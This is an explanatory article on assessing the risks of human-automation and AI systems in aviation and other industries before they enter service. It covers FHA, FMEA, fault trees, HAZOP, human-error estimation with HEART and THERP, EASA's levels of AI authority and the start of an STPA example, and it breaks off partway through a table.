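# Risk assessment of human-automation systems before deployment: what it catches, what it misses and whether it reduces accidents

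## What is a design-stage risk assessment of a human-automation system?

A design-stage risk assessment is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, carried out before the system enters service, with a judgement of how serious and how likely each one is. Aircraft manufacturers, nuclear and chemical plant operators and makers of medical equipment carry out these assessments, often because a regulator requires one before the system can enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for aircraft. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes the purpose of an assessment as systematically identifying the risks in a design and showing that the design meets its safety requirements.

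A human-automation system consists of people and automated equipment, including AI, that share a task and affect each other's actions. Examples are a pilot with an autopilot and a nurse with a patient monitor. Assessing such a system means predicting what the equipment and the person will do and how each will respond to the other.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood and mitigation

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. An aircraft with an unnoticed slow hydraulic leak is in such a state even if it lands safely. Aviation regulators mostly use a narrower term, "failure condition". The FAA's compliance guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a condition that affects the aircraft or people and that failures or errors cause or contribute to. Some hazards fall outside that definition because the interaction between people and equipment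 can create a hazard even when nothing has failed and nobody has made an obvious mistake.

Severity is how bad the consequences would be. In aviation, likelihood is the average number of times engineers expect a failure condition to occur per flight hour, calculated over the working lives of all aircraft of a type. The FAA requires failure conditions with worse consequences to be less likely.

| Severity class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
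|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | So much work or distress that the crew may not do their tasks properly | 1 in 10 million |
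| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | 1 in 1 billion |

("Hazardous" in this table is the name of one severity class. A hazard can belong to any class.)

The billion-hour figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷, for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). The number is a convention for sorting designs, and the FAA warns that it is neither a goal nor a forecast for the accident rate. Meeting it is also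 not enough, because a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not count if experience shows that the event can happen.

A mitigation is anything that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences milder. The FAA lists eleven design techniques, including backup systems, physical separation of components, warnings, and written procedures for the crew, and says that one alone is seldom adequate. Suppose a backup can fail without anyone noticing, and regular checks keep the chance that it has already failed at 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance of losing both systems at one in a billion per hour, the main system can fail no more than about once per million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so engineers must also look for events that would disable both, such as a fire or a burst tyre.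 Warnings and procedures also depend on somebody acting on them.

### From description to acceptance

In civil aviation, the work proceeds from a functional hazard assessment (FHA) to a preliminary safety assessment and then a final safety assessment. Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft as a V. The left side runs down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each system and then for individual items. The bottom is where they build the hardware and software. The right side runs up from tests of the items to tests of the systems and then of the aircraft.

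The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first describes the system's boundaries, its connections to other systems and the functions it must perform. The FHA follows, near the top left of the V. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and give every failure a severity class. They do not need a detailed design for this. For example, a low-cabin-pressure warning could stay silent when the pressure falls, or sound when nothing is wrong, whatever sensor drives it. The FAA wants applicants to treat the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and to assess unwanted alerts. It also expects them to update the FHA as the design develops.

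*Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes three uses for this early list. It supplies the safety requirements, it sets the hazards that later analyses examine, and its severity classes determine how rigorously engineers must check each function. A poor FHA can therefore lead to an unsafe aircraft that passes every test, because the tests check the design against the wrong requirements.

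In the preliminary assessment, still on the left of the V, engineers work out how the proposed architecture could produce each failure condition on the list. If two channels share a power supply, the problem is easier to fix at this stage than after the system is built. The final assessment comes on the right of the V, once engineers can examine the built system. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers*, a guide to the industry standard for these assessments, explains that the early stages evaluate preliminary designs from the top down, while the final stage verifies the implemented design from the bottom up.

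For a minor failure condition, the FAA may accept a review of the design and its installation, but for a catastrophic one in a complex system it expects both engineering judgement and calculation. The applicant submits its conclusions with the supporting data, the assumptions, and any actions that the crew or mechanics must take, and the FAA decides whether the design complies. Meeting the numerical limits is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. Other industries often call the equivalent argument and evidence a safety case.

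### Three roles for the human

People appear in these documents as a source of error. The FAA asks applicants to consider the mistakes a crew could reasonably make after a failure and the mistakes mechanics could make during maintenance. In this role a person resembles an unreliable component, and the designer's task is to prevent mistakes or limit their effects, for instance by putting a guard over a switch.

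People are also treated in the assessment as a safeguard against machine failure. An applicant may count on the crew to recognise a failure and reduce its effects, although the FAA does not allow this as a substitute for sound design. Where compliance depends on a human response, the applicant must verify that the system gives the indication, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists help judge this, and complex cases may need a simulator or a flight test. Each such expectation is an operator assumption, which is a statement about what the human will notice, decide or do, and how fast, that the assessment relies on.

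The FAA treats these assumptions as either acceptable or not, and does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Analysts may treat the corrective action as accomplished if the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. If the action is not achievable, the applicant has to change the task or the system. This scheme has no clear category for a response that most crews would manage most of the time, but not reliably. The FAA does ask applicants to work out what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, which at least shows how much depends on the crew.

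The operator's behaviour also changes with the machine's. Operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency notes in a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, revisits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's older observation that as automation takes over more of a job, the person is left with exhausting monitoring and needs more training for the rare situations the machine cannot handle.

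The same nurse can be a source of error, a safeguard and a person whose behaviour the automation changes. Suppose a pump gives a patient a painkiller that can slow breathing, and a monitor sounds an alarm if the patient's blood oxygen drops. The nurse is a source of error if they enter the wrong dose. If a fault makes the pump run too fast, the nurse is the safeguard who responds to the alarm and stops it, and the risk assessment probably includes an estimate of how quickly they will arrive. But the sensor also slips off the patient's finger several times an hour, setting off the alarm each time. The nurse learns that most alarms mean nothing and begins to finish with the patient in the next bed before responding. The response time now depends partly on how often the monitor gives false alarms, which the assessment left out because it treated response time as a property of the nurse.

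Suppose, for example, that a monitor detects 95 of every 100 real emergencies and the nurse answers 90% of those alarms in time, so about 86 patients get help. The manufacturer then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 99, but the extra false alarms cut the share of timely answers to 80%, and only 79 patients get help. An analyst who assumed the nurse would still answer 90% in time would have predicted 89 and recorded an improvement. The outcome is a collaboration failure, meaning harm or danger that arises from how people and automation work together, whether or not any component has broken.

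### Automation that acts, advises or shares decisions

The person's role depends on which tasks the designer gives the machine. Some automation acts, as when an autopilot holds an altitude while the crew watch. Other automation only advises, and a person decides and acts. An AI system can also share the decision with a person by proposing a course of action, revising it in response to objections and carrying out part of it.

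EASA's March 2024 concept paper set out a scale for AI with three levels, each divided in two. EASA's 2026 paper adds a Level 0 below them for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

| Level | Relationship | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person | The person |
| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | The person, with the AI's support | The person |
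| 2A | Cooperation | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI can act on tasks set in advance; the person can override it |
| 2B | Collaboration | The person and the AI, working jointly on a shared goal | Either, and they can redivide the work as they go; the person can override the AI |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a human safeguard | The AI | The AI, while a person monitors remotely |
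| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | The AI | The AI |

At Level 2 the machine can carry out a choice, which it can't do at Level 1, but the human still oversees everything and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the machine has full authority.

Two prototypes show how fine the divisions are. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes an assistant that helps pilots choose a new destination when weather closes the planned airport and its alternate. The search takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes, while the assistant offers up to three airports in under a minute. The pilots can question its choices, which places it between 2A and 2B. The second prototype suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. If the controller does nothing for a short period, the system puts the new order into effect, and the paper rates it 2A. This default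 matters a good deal to a risk assessor because the result is the same whether the controller agrees or has not looked at the screen.

The levels describe how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is. A Level 1B adviser that recommends the wrong airport to a crew short of fuel could contribute to a catastrophe even though it controls nothing. EASA therefore grades an application's criticality separately, and in 2024 it said it would initially keep machine learning out of the most critical aircraft items. A manufacturer that adds AI must still do the ordinary safety assessment, which follows the same principles, with extra guidance for issues specific to AI. A draft from EASA (2026) extends that guidance to Level 3, and EASA has separately proposed formal rules.

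The assessor also has more to examine when the machine has more authority. Regulators used to treat a pilot's flying into severe weather as human error and a matter of pilot qualification. Mbaye and colleagues point out that once software is responsible for detecting and avoiding the weather, the same lapse becomes a design question. They propose widening the FHA to cover hazards that arise without any failure, including those from interactions between people, software and hardware. But they acknowledge that engineers may know little about those interactions so early in a design.

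### Finding hazards and reducing accidents

Researchers need different evidence to judge whether an assessment finds the hazards than to judge whether finding them reduces accidents. To check whether assessments find hazards, they can compare a team's list with the hazards that later appeared in service, or give several teams the same design and compare their lists. To check whether assessments reduce accidents, they need accident rates with and without assessments, and some way to rule out other explanations such as better engines or better training.

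An assessment can identify hazards correctly without reducing accidents. A team may find a hazard but judge it too rare to fix, or management may accept a mitigation that does not work. A long and accurate list may also consist mostly of hazards that would never have hurt anyone.

The FAA acknowledged, in justifying its 2024 rule, that the previous regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one further failure together could cause a catastrophic accident. An applicant could therefore complete the required assessment and leave a serious hazard in place. The FAA defends its Concorde-era probability limits by pointing to the acceptable safety of aircraft in service. But those aircraft also had fail-safe design, flight testing and trained crews, so we cannot tell from their record how much of their safety came from the assessments.

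## How do failure-based methods account for the human operator?

Most methods engineers use for design-stage risk assessment start from a failure. The analyst supposes that a function stops working, a part breaks or a valve stays shut, then traces the causes or consequences. Four common examples are functional hazard assessment (FHA), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers developed these methods mainly to study equipment. To include a person, the analyst has to describe that person in the same terms, usually as something that either works or fails.

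Aircraft manufacturers tend to combine the methods. They use the FHA to set the targets, FMEAs to identify individual failures, and fault trees to check whether combinations of failures stay within the targets. HAZOP is more common in chemical plants.

### Functional hazard assessment

In an FHA, experts ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or started when it should not. They record the answers in a table that lists the function, the phase of flight, the failure condition, its effects and any mitigations. Mbaye and colleagues point out that the industry standard specifies what the table must contain but gives little help with identifying the functions, so the list of functions can depend on who draws it up. The FAA also wants analysts to consider failures in combination, because several minor or major failures can together be hazardous or catastrophic.

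The FAA also describes the probability limit for each severity class in words. A major condition must be "remote", meaning it might occur several times over the lives of a number of aircraft of one type. A catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to occur in the life of the whole fleet. Failure-rate data are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a result up to twice the numerical limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

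Extra workload and distress for the crew count among the effects of a failure, so they can raise its severity class. The crew's ability to recognise the failure and act on it, which the FAA calls an alleviating factor, can lower the class.

Suppose a system controlling engine power starts to reduce it during a landing approach. If the pilots notice the speed falling and push the thrust levers forward, they have more work and a smaller safety margin, so the condition is major. If they do not notice, the aircraft may stall and crash, so the condition is catastrophic. The limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major condition and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, so an analyst who expects the pilots to notice can accept this failure 10,000 times as often as one who does not.

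That judgement also affects how much equipment goes into the aircraft. In an invented example, the system relies on one sensor that gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. That rate, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is within the limit for a major condition. The same design would be unacceptable for a catastrophic condition, because the rate is too high and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The engineers would need at least a second sensor and a way to detect when the two disagree. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both give a false reading in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition.

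The amount of scrutiny changes too. For a major condition, the FAA usually accepts a design review and a good service record if the system resembles one already in service. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing classified one failure of the 737 MAX's flight controls as major because it assumed pilots would respond in time, so the supporting systems had to meet only the requirements for a major hazard.

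### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, the analyst takes a list of components, asks how each could fail, and traces each failure's effect on the neighbouring equipment and then on the whole system. The analyst records the results in a table with one row for each way of failing. The FAA notes that a well-designed table can also help to expose latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen.

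Modern electronic units contain too many components for analysts to examine every way each one could fail. Instead, they often consider the function the unit performs and ask how that function could fail. This leaves more uncertainty, but they can offset it by assuming that every failure of the unit leads to the outcome they are worried about. Even a component-level FMEA usually covers only the dominant failures. It may miss obscure ones, such as the FAA's example of an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch the fault.

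Failure-based methods can treat a person as a component. The analyst lists the steps of a task instead of the parts of a machine, and considers how each step could go wrong. A nurse setting up an infusion pump might enter the wrong dose, enter the right number in the wrong units, or skip the final check. The same approach can cover software that advises people. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), a report from a European research project on digital assistants in aviation, suggests using FMEA on a machine-learning tool that warns when a landing approach is becoming unstable. One failure mode would be a warning about a stable approach.

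Many industries rank the rows by a risk priority number. The team scores each failure, typically from 1 to 10, for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm. It then multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high number means the team should deal with the failure sooner. The objection is that the scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 does not mean twice as bad as a severity of 4. Multiplying the scores treats the gaps between ranks as measured quantities.

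The choice of scale can therefore change the priorities, even when both scales put the severity levels in the same order. Suppose failure A could kill someone but is rare and fairly easy to detect, and scores 9 × 2 × 2 = 36. Failure B is a moderate nuisance and scores 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, so the team fixes B first. If the team had instead labelled the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, A's severity would be 256 and B's would be 8. A would then score 1,024 and B 96, so the team would fix A first.

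The detection score can also hide an assumption about the operator. A frozen navigation display might have a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 3. If the team believes that pilots will see the problem at once, it might give detection a 2, for a product of 54. If pilots tend not to notice a frozen display that still looks normal, detection might deserve a 9, which raises the product to 243. A reader who sees only the product can't tell that it depends on a guess about pilots' attention.

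An FMEA also considers failures mostly one row at a time, so it could miss how a hospital monitor's false alarms slow a nurse's response to real ones. Looking at each row alone, the team might reasonably rate a false alarm as a nuisance and a real emergency as well controlled because a nurse will answer the alarm.

### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and its immediate causes underneath, then keeps tracing causes until each branch ends in an event with a known or estimated probability. An FMEA can supply many of these lowest events.

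Two kinds of junction connect the causes. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities roughly add up if they are small. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. The finished tree shows which combinations of causes would produce the event and gives an estimate of its probability.

Human error can go under an AND gate or an OR gate. Ronald Boring, in *Frontiers of Engineering*, shows it joined to a hardware failure by an OR gate, so either one makes the system fail. For example, cooling water might not flow because the pump has broken or because a mechanic left a valve shut. If the chance of a broken pump were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a shut valve were 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of losing the water would be about 11 in 10,000, with most of the risk coming from the mechanic's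 error.

Under an AND gate, the person is a safeguard. The following example uses invented numbers. The automation issues a wrong command once in 100,000 hours, and the operator fails to correct it 1 time in 100. The unwanted event is a wrong command that nobody corrects:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That would just meet the aviation limit for a hazardous condition. Now suppose the operator misses half of the wrong commands:

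10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The result is fifty times worse and no longer acceptable for a hazardous condition, although the equipment is as reliable as before. To return to 10⁻⁷ without relying more on the operator, the engineers would have to make the automation fifty times more reliable.

The probability in the tree must be that of the operator missing this particular command in the circumstances where it would occur. An operator who corrects 99% of mistakes in ordinary work may do much worse if the wrong command looks plausible. The operator may also have no good information to check the command against. If a faulty sensor causes the wrong command and also supplies the operator's display, the display will agree with the automation, and the two events under the AND gate are no longer independent.

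Aircraft engineers address this problem with common mode analysis, which tests whether events that are treated as independent in the fault tree actually are. The FAA's examples of shared causes include sensors that feed several systems and errors in the crew's operation of the aircraft. A careful analyst could therefore find the shared sensor, but would also have to recognise that the pilot's judgement is among the things it can disable.

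Some organisations use a bow-tie diagram, which shows the threats that could lead to a loss of control on the left, the possible consequences on the right, and the controls that prevent the event or limit the harm in between. An operator's response can be one of these controls, and the analyst can add "escalation factors", such as fatigue, that would weaken it. The SafeTeam Consortium tried the method on automated aviation systems at a two-day workshop in September 2024 with 21 of its members. They found it useful for conventional hazards but unsuitable for higher levels of automation, partly because adding human-machine interactions made the diagrams too complicated. The participants were giving their opinions on prototypes and did not test whether the diagrams missed hazards that later occurred.

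### HAZOP

A HAZOP is a series of meetings. The team usually includes designers, people who operate similar plants, and a leader who keeps the discussion in order. They start with detailed drawings or a written procedure and divide the design into small sections. For each section, they combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" with a property such as flow, pressure or temperature. Typical deviations are "no flow" and "more pressure". The team asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and what protection the design already has. It records the answers in a worksheet, along with recommended changes and unresolved questions.

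Suppose a pump fills a tank with solvent, and an operator shuts a valve when the level is high enough. When the team reaches the guide word "late", it asks what happens if the valve closes too late. The tank overflows, and the operator might be late because they are busy with a fault elsewhere in the plant. The tank has a high-level alarm, but it sounds in the same control room, for the same busy operator, so the distraction also weakens the safeguard. The team might recommend a switch that stops the pump automatically.

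A less attentive team could list "operator error" as a cause and "operator responds to alarm" as a safeguard without examining either further. The guide words prompt the team to think about flows and pressures, but whether it also considers what the operator knows and is doing at that moment depends largely on who takes part.

Teams can apply similar prompts to human tasks. The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body for the energy industry, describes checklists of possible mistakes, such as leaving out a step, doing it in the wrong order or doing it to the wrong piece of equipment. The note describes HAZOP as one way to find the tasks in which a mistake would be serious enough to need closer study. Teams doing a HAZOP do not normally calculate how likely the mistake is.

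### Estimating the probability of human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating the probability of human error. Most of the dozens of approaches Boring describes start with a standard error rate for a type of task and adjust it for the conditions.

The Energy Institute illustrates the process with a crane that has to carry a container over a production area, where a dropped load could release flammable gas. The analysts watched a crew at the site and divided the job into seven steps, some with substeps. A group of crane operators, supervisors and trainers then went through the steps, looking for possible errors and ways to recover from them. A test lift of half a metre should reveal a sling that was too weak, but the group found no way to recover if the operator moved the container too fast and it hit the plant.

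To put a number on the risk, the team used the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the engineer Jerry Williams introduced in 1985. HEART has nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst chooses the type of task, decides which conditions apply, and judges how strongly each one applies on a scale from 0 to 1. *Nurse-Task Matching Decision Support System Based on FSPC-HEART Method*, which applies the technique to nursing, gives the formula. In simpler notation it is:

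error probability = nominal probability × [(M₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

M is the maximum multiplier for a condition, and p is the proportion of its effect that the analyst thinks is present. If p is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. If p is 1, the full multiplier applies. If the calculated error probability is above 1, the analyst treats the error as certain.

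For the crane, the nominal error probability was 0.003, or three errors in 1,000 lifts. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11. The team judged the pressure real but not extreme and used a factor of 6, which corresponds to a proportion of 0.5, because (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The estimate was 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, or 18 errors in 1,000 lifts. The team considered this too high for such a critical task and recommended relieving the time pressure, improving communication and changing how the crew check lifting equipment.

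The proportion is a matter of judgement, and it has a large effect on the estimate. A proportion of 0.2 would have given 0.009, and the full effect would have given 0.033. Further conditions multiply the result again. If the crew were also slightly unfamiliar with the job, an analyst might apply a tenth of the effect of unfamiliarity, which has a maximum multiplier of 17. Multiplying by the resulting factor of (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6 would raise the estimate from 0.018 to about 0.047.

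The evidence for the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked them against about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 papers met their standards for sample size and usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because new evidence supported the multiplier and others because they found nothing to challenge it. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They found one relevant new study on the effect of having more people than the job needs, which concerned learner drivers taking a test with another candidate in the car.

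Bell and Williams conclude that the conditions do affect performance but that the size of the effects is uncertain. Although Williams was reviewing his own method, the conclusion seems reasonable. HEART is therefore probably more useful for deciding whether to fix the time pressure or the display than for proving that operators will make fewer than 18 errors in 1,000 attempts.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divides work more finely. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The Energy Institute cites an example from THERP's tables in which an operator chooses the wrong control from a row of similar ones identified only by labels. The listed probability is 0.003, which the analyst can multiply by up to 3 for worse conditions or divide by up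 to 3 for better ones. The analyst arranges the errors in a sequence of tasks and combines their probabilities to find the chance that the whole sequence fails.

### When one error makes another more likely

As with an AND gate, analysts can't simply multiply the probabilities of separate errors, because the errors may not be independent. An operator who has misunderstood the situation is likely to get the next step wrong too. A colleague who checks the work may miss the error because they trust the operator or are looking at the same misleading screen.

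THERP has five levels of dependence for this. In the formulas below, k is the probability that the second person would make the error if the first person's failure had no influence. The example again uses the wrong command that occurs once in 100,000 hours, but now two people watch for it, and each would miss it 1 time in 100 if working independently. The numbers are again invented.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs after the first has | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both miss the command | Uncorrected commands per hour |
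|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |

With one person watching, the result was 10⁻⁷. Adding a fully independent second person lowers it by a factor of 100, but adding one whose errors depend highly on the first person's errors only halves it. The second person's skill helps little when there is dependence. Even if they never erred when working alone (k = 0), they would still err 1 time in 20 under low dependence and 1 time in 2 under high dependence once the first person had erred.

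The fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 that determine these results have no documented basis, according to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the fractions from experiments. They used records of student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%, because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they compared how often the second failed after the first failed with how often it would fail by itself. In one pair, the first action failed in a third of the trials and both failed in 1 trial out of 12. The second action therefore failed in about a quarter of the trials in which the first failed,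 which gave a dependence of about 25%.

Yang and Park's eight example pairs ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" value of 14%. Analysts may therefore have been underestimating dependence, but each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, which is too few to show it. The examples also include only pairs that failed together at least once, leaving out any that showed no dependence. Yang and Park had to borrow the value of k from another method, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

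The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach in a general method it published in 2021. Analysts using the method's dependency model examine how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. For example, a missed step might leave less time for the following one. Some nuclear analysts also set a minimum for the combined probability of a string of human errors, because multiplying several small probabilities can produce an implausibly low figure for a real crew.

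These formulas describe dependence between human actions. Failures of the operator and the automation can also be dependent, for example when both rely on the same faulty sensor or when the operator has learned to trust the automation. An analyst could use the THERP formula for high dependence to raise the operator's chance of missing a wrong command from 0.01 to about 0.5, but the handbook's numbers are no better supported for this use than for their original one.

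### Taking credit for the crew

In aviation, the FAA handles this uncertainty by setting conditions under which an applicant may count on the crew's response when assessing a failure, rather than by asking for a probability of crew error. The crew must be able to deal with the problem without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The assessment must account for the information they receive, how complicated the action is and how long they take to respond. It should also agree with experience in service and with acceptable human factors evaluations. The flight manual must include any action that the applicant relies on to lower a severity class.

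Applicants can take this credit in numerical assessments too. In a fault tree, this means setting the operator's probability of failure to zero, which is more optimistic than the 0.01 in the worked example. When applicants verify that the crew will respond, the FAA also lets them assume that the warning system works. But if losing both a system and its warning would be catastrophic, that combination has to be extremely improbable.

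Taking credit for human intervention in the FHA can imply a very high standard of human performance. In the earlier example of the system that reduces engine power on approach, an analyst might classify the failure as major because they expect the pilots to correct it. The failure may then occur at a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. To keep the resulting crashes within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the pilots could miss the failure no more than once in 10,000 times. HEART's nominal error rate for the crane operation, a task with a procedure and some checking, is 30 times higher. That rate may not apply to pilots, and a real system may fail much less often than its limit allows. But the applicant never has to state or defend the figure of 1 in 10,000.

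The FAA partly guards against this by calling for closer evaluation of the warning and the crew's likely response when a late or missing response would have a severe result. For highly integrated systems, it also wants applicants to consider the effects of relying too much on crews and mechanics. Whether an applicant has done enough is a matter of judgement, though, so a manufacturer and a regulator who share an optimistic view of pilots could agree that these requirements have been met.

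Regulators have reasons to be wary of numbers for pilot error. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and found that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory" either. HEART and THERP show part of the difficulty, because an analyst with a design just over the limit could bring it under by changing a proportion from 0.5 to 0.2, and the regulator would have little evidence to object with.

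The argument for using numbers anyway is that leaving them out doesn't remove the uncertainty. If assessors only judge whether the response is reasonable, they could count a crew that responds correctly 95% of the time as reliable, along with one that does so 99.99% of the time. Researchers do apply HEART to flying, for instance in *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach*. The NTSB argued in 2019 that more rigorous methods had probably become available since the earlier study, and it asked the FAA to develop tools for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. In GAMA (2023), a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association also made recommendations on flight crew assumptions, pilot response time and human error analysis. The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise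 documenting pilot response times, but it does not add a calculation of crew error.

A fault tree can be useful even if the analyst doesn't know the operator's true error rate. The FAA's general advice on uncertain assumptions is to add a margin of safety or to show that the conclusion does not depend on them. In the worked example, the design is acceptable for a hazardous condition if the operator misses 1 wrong command in 100, but not if the operator misses 2 or more, apart from the small tolerance the FAA allows. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right for a system nobody has operated yet. It would be safer to change the design so that it passes at either rate.

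## How do interaction-based methods look for unsafe collaboration?

Failure-based methods start by assuming that something has stopped working. But in some accidents, the equipment does what its designers specified and the people respond reasonably to what they can see. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register the landing. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, therefore stayed locked, as they should in flight. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and had little runway left, so they increased engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

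A less serious case in the handbook comes from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. The cause was the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. The university could have bought stronger pedals or blamed the pilots, but neither would have corrected the software.

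Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can study a system one part at a time only if each part behaves the same alone as it does among the others and no feedback loops connect them. Neither condition holds for the nurse whose response slowed as the monitor's false alarms increased. Interaction-based methods start from the exchanges between people and machines and look for ways these could become dangerous, whether or not anything fails.

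### STPA: from losses to a control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA. The method treats safety as a control problem. In STPA, a "controller" is a decision-maker, human or automatic, that gives commands to something and receives information about the result.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) contains an invented example that suits the method well, although the paper uses it to illustrate a different method. An airport gives its air traffic controllers an AI adviser that recommends changes to the landing schedule. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the controller and the adviser each work out where to fit it in. The controller then uses their own plan or accepts the adviser's. The idea came from a December 2023 incident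 in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner.

The first step of STPA is to list the losses that the people responsible want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main loss is death or injury. One hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation. Another is that an aircraft is still in the air with too little fuel to land safely. The list leaves out possible causes of hazards, such as a distracted controller, because naming causes this early tends to narrow the search. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "aircraft must land before their fuel falls below the safe reserve".

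In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The air traffic controller is at the top and gives flight crews their place in the landing order, headings, speeds and instructions to hold. The crews fly the aircraft. Radar and radio carry information back to the controller. In this version, the adviser receives radar positions and flight schedules and shows the controller a proposed order to accept or reject, but it has no link to the crews.

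Drawing the diagram can itself expose a problem. Leveson and Thomas suggest taking each responsibility, asking what information the decision-maker needs to carry it out, and checking that they receive it. The adviser needs to account for fuel emergencies, but crews declare these to the controller by radio, and no arrow in the diagram shows the message reaching the adviser. Unless somebody enters the emergency by hand, the adviser will keep proposing orders as if the aircraft had plenty of fuel.

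### Unsafe commands and their causes

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. These are commands that create a hazard in a particular situation when they are given, withheld, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. An analyst might write the following for the air traffic controller.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
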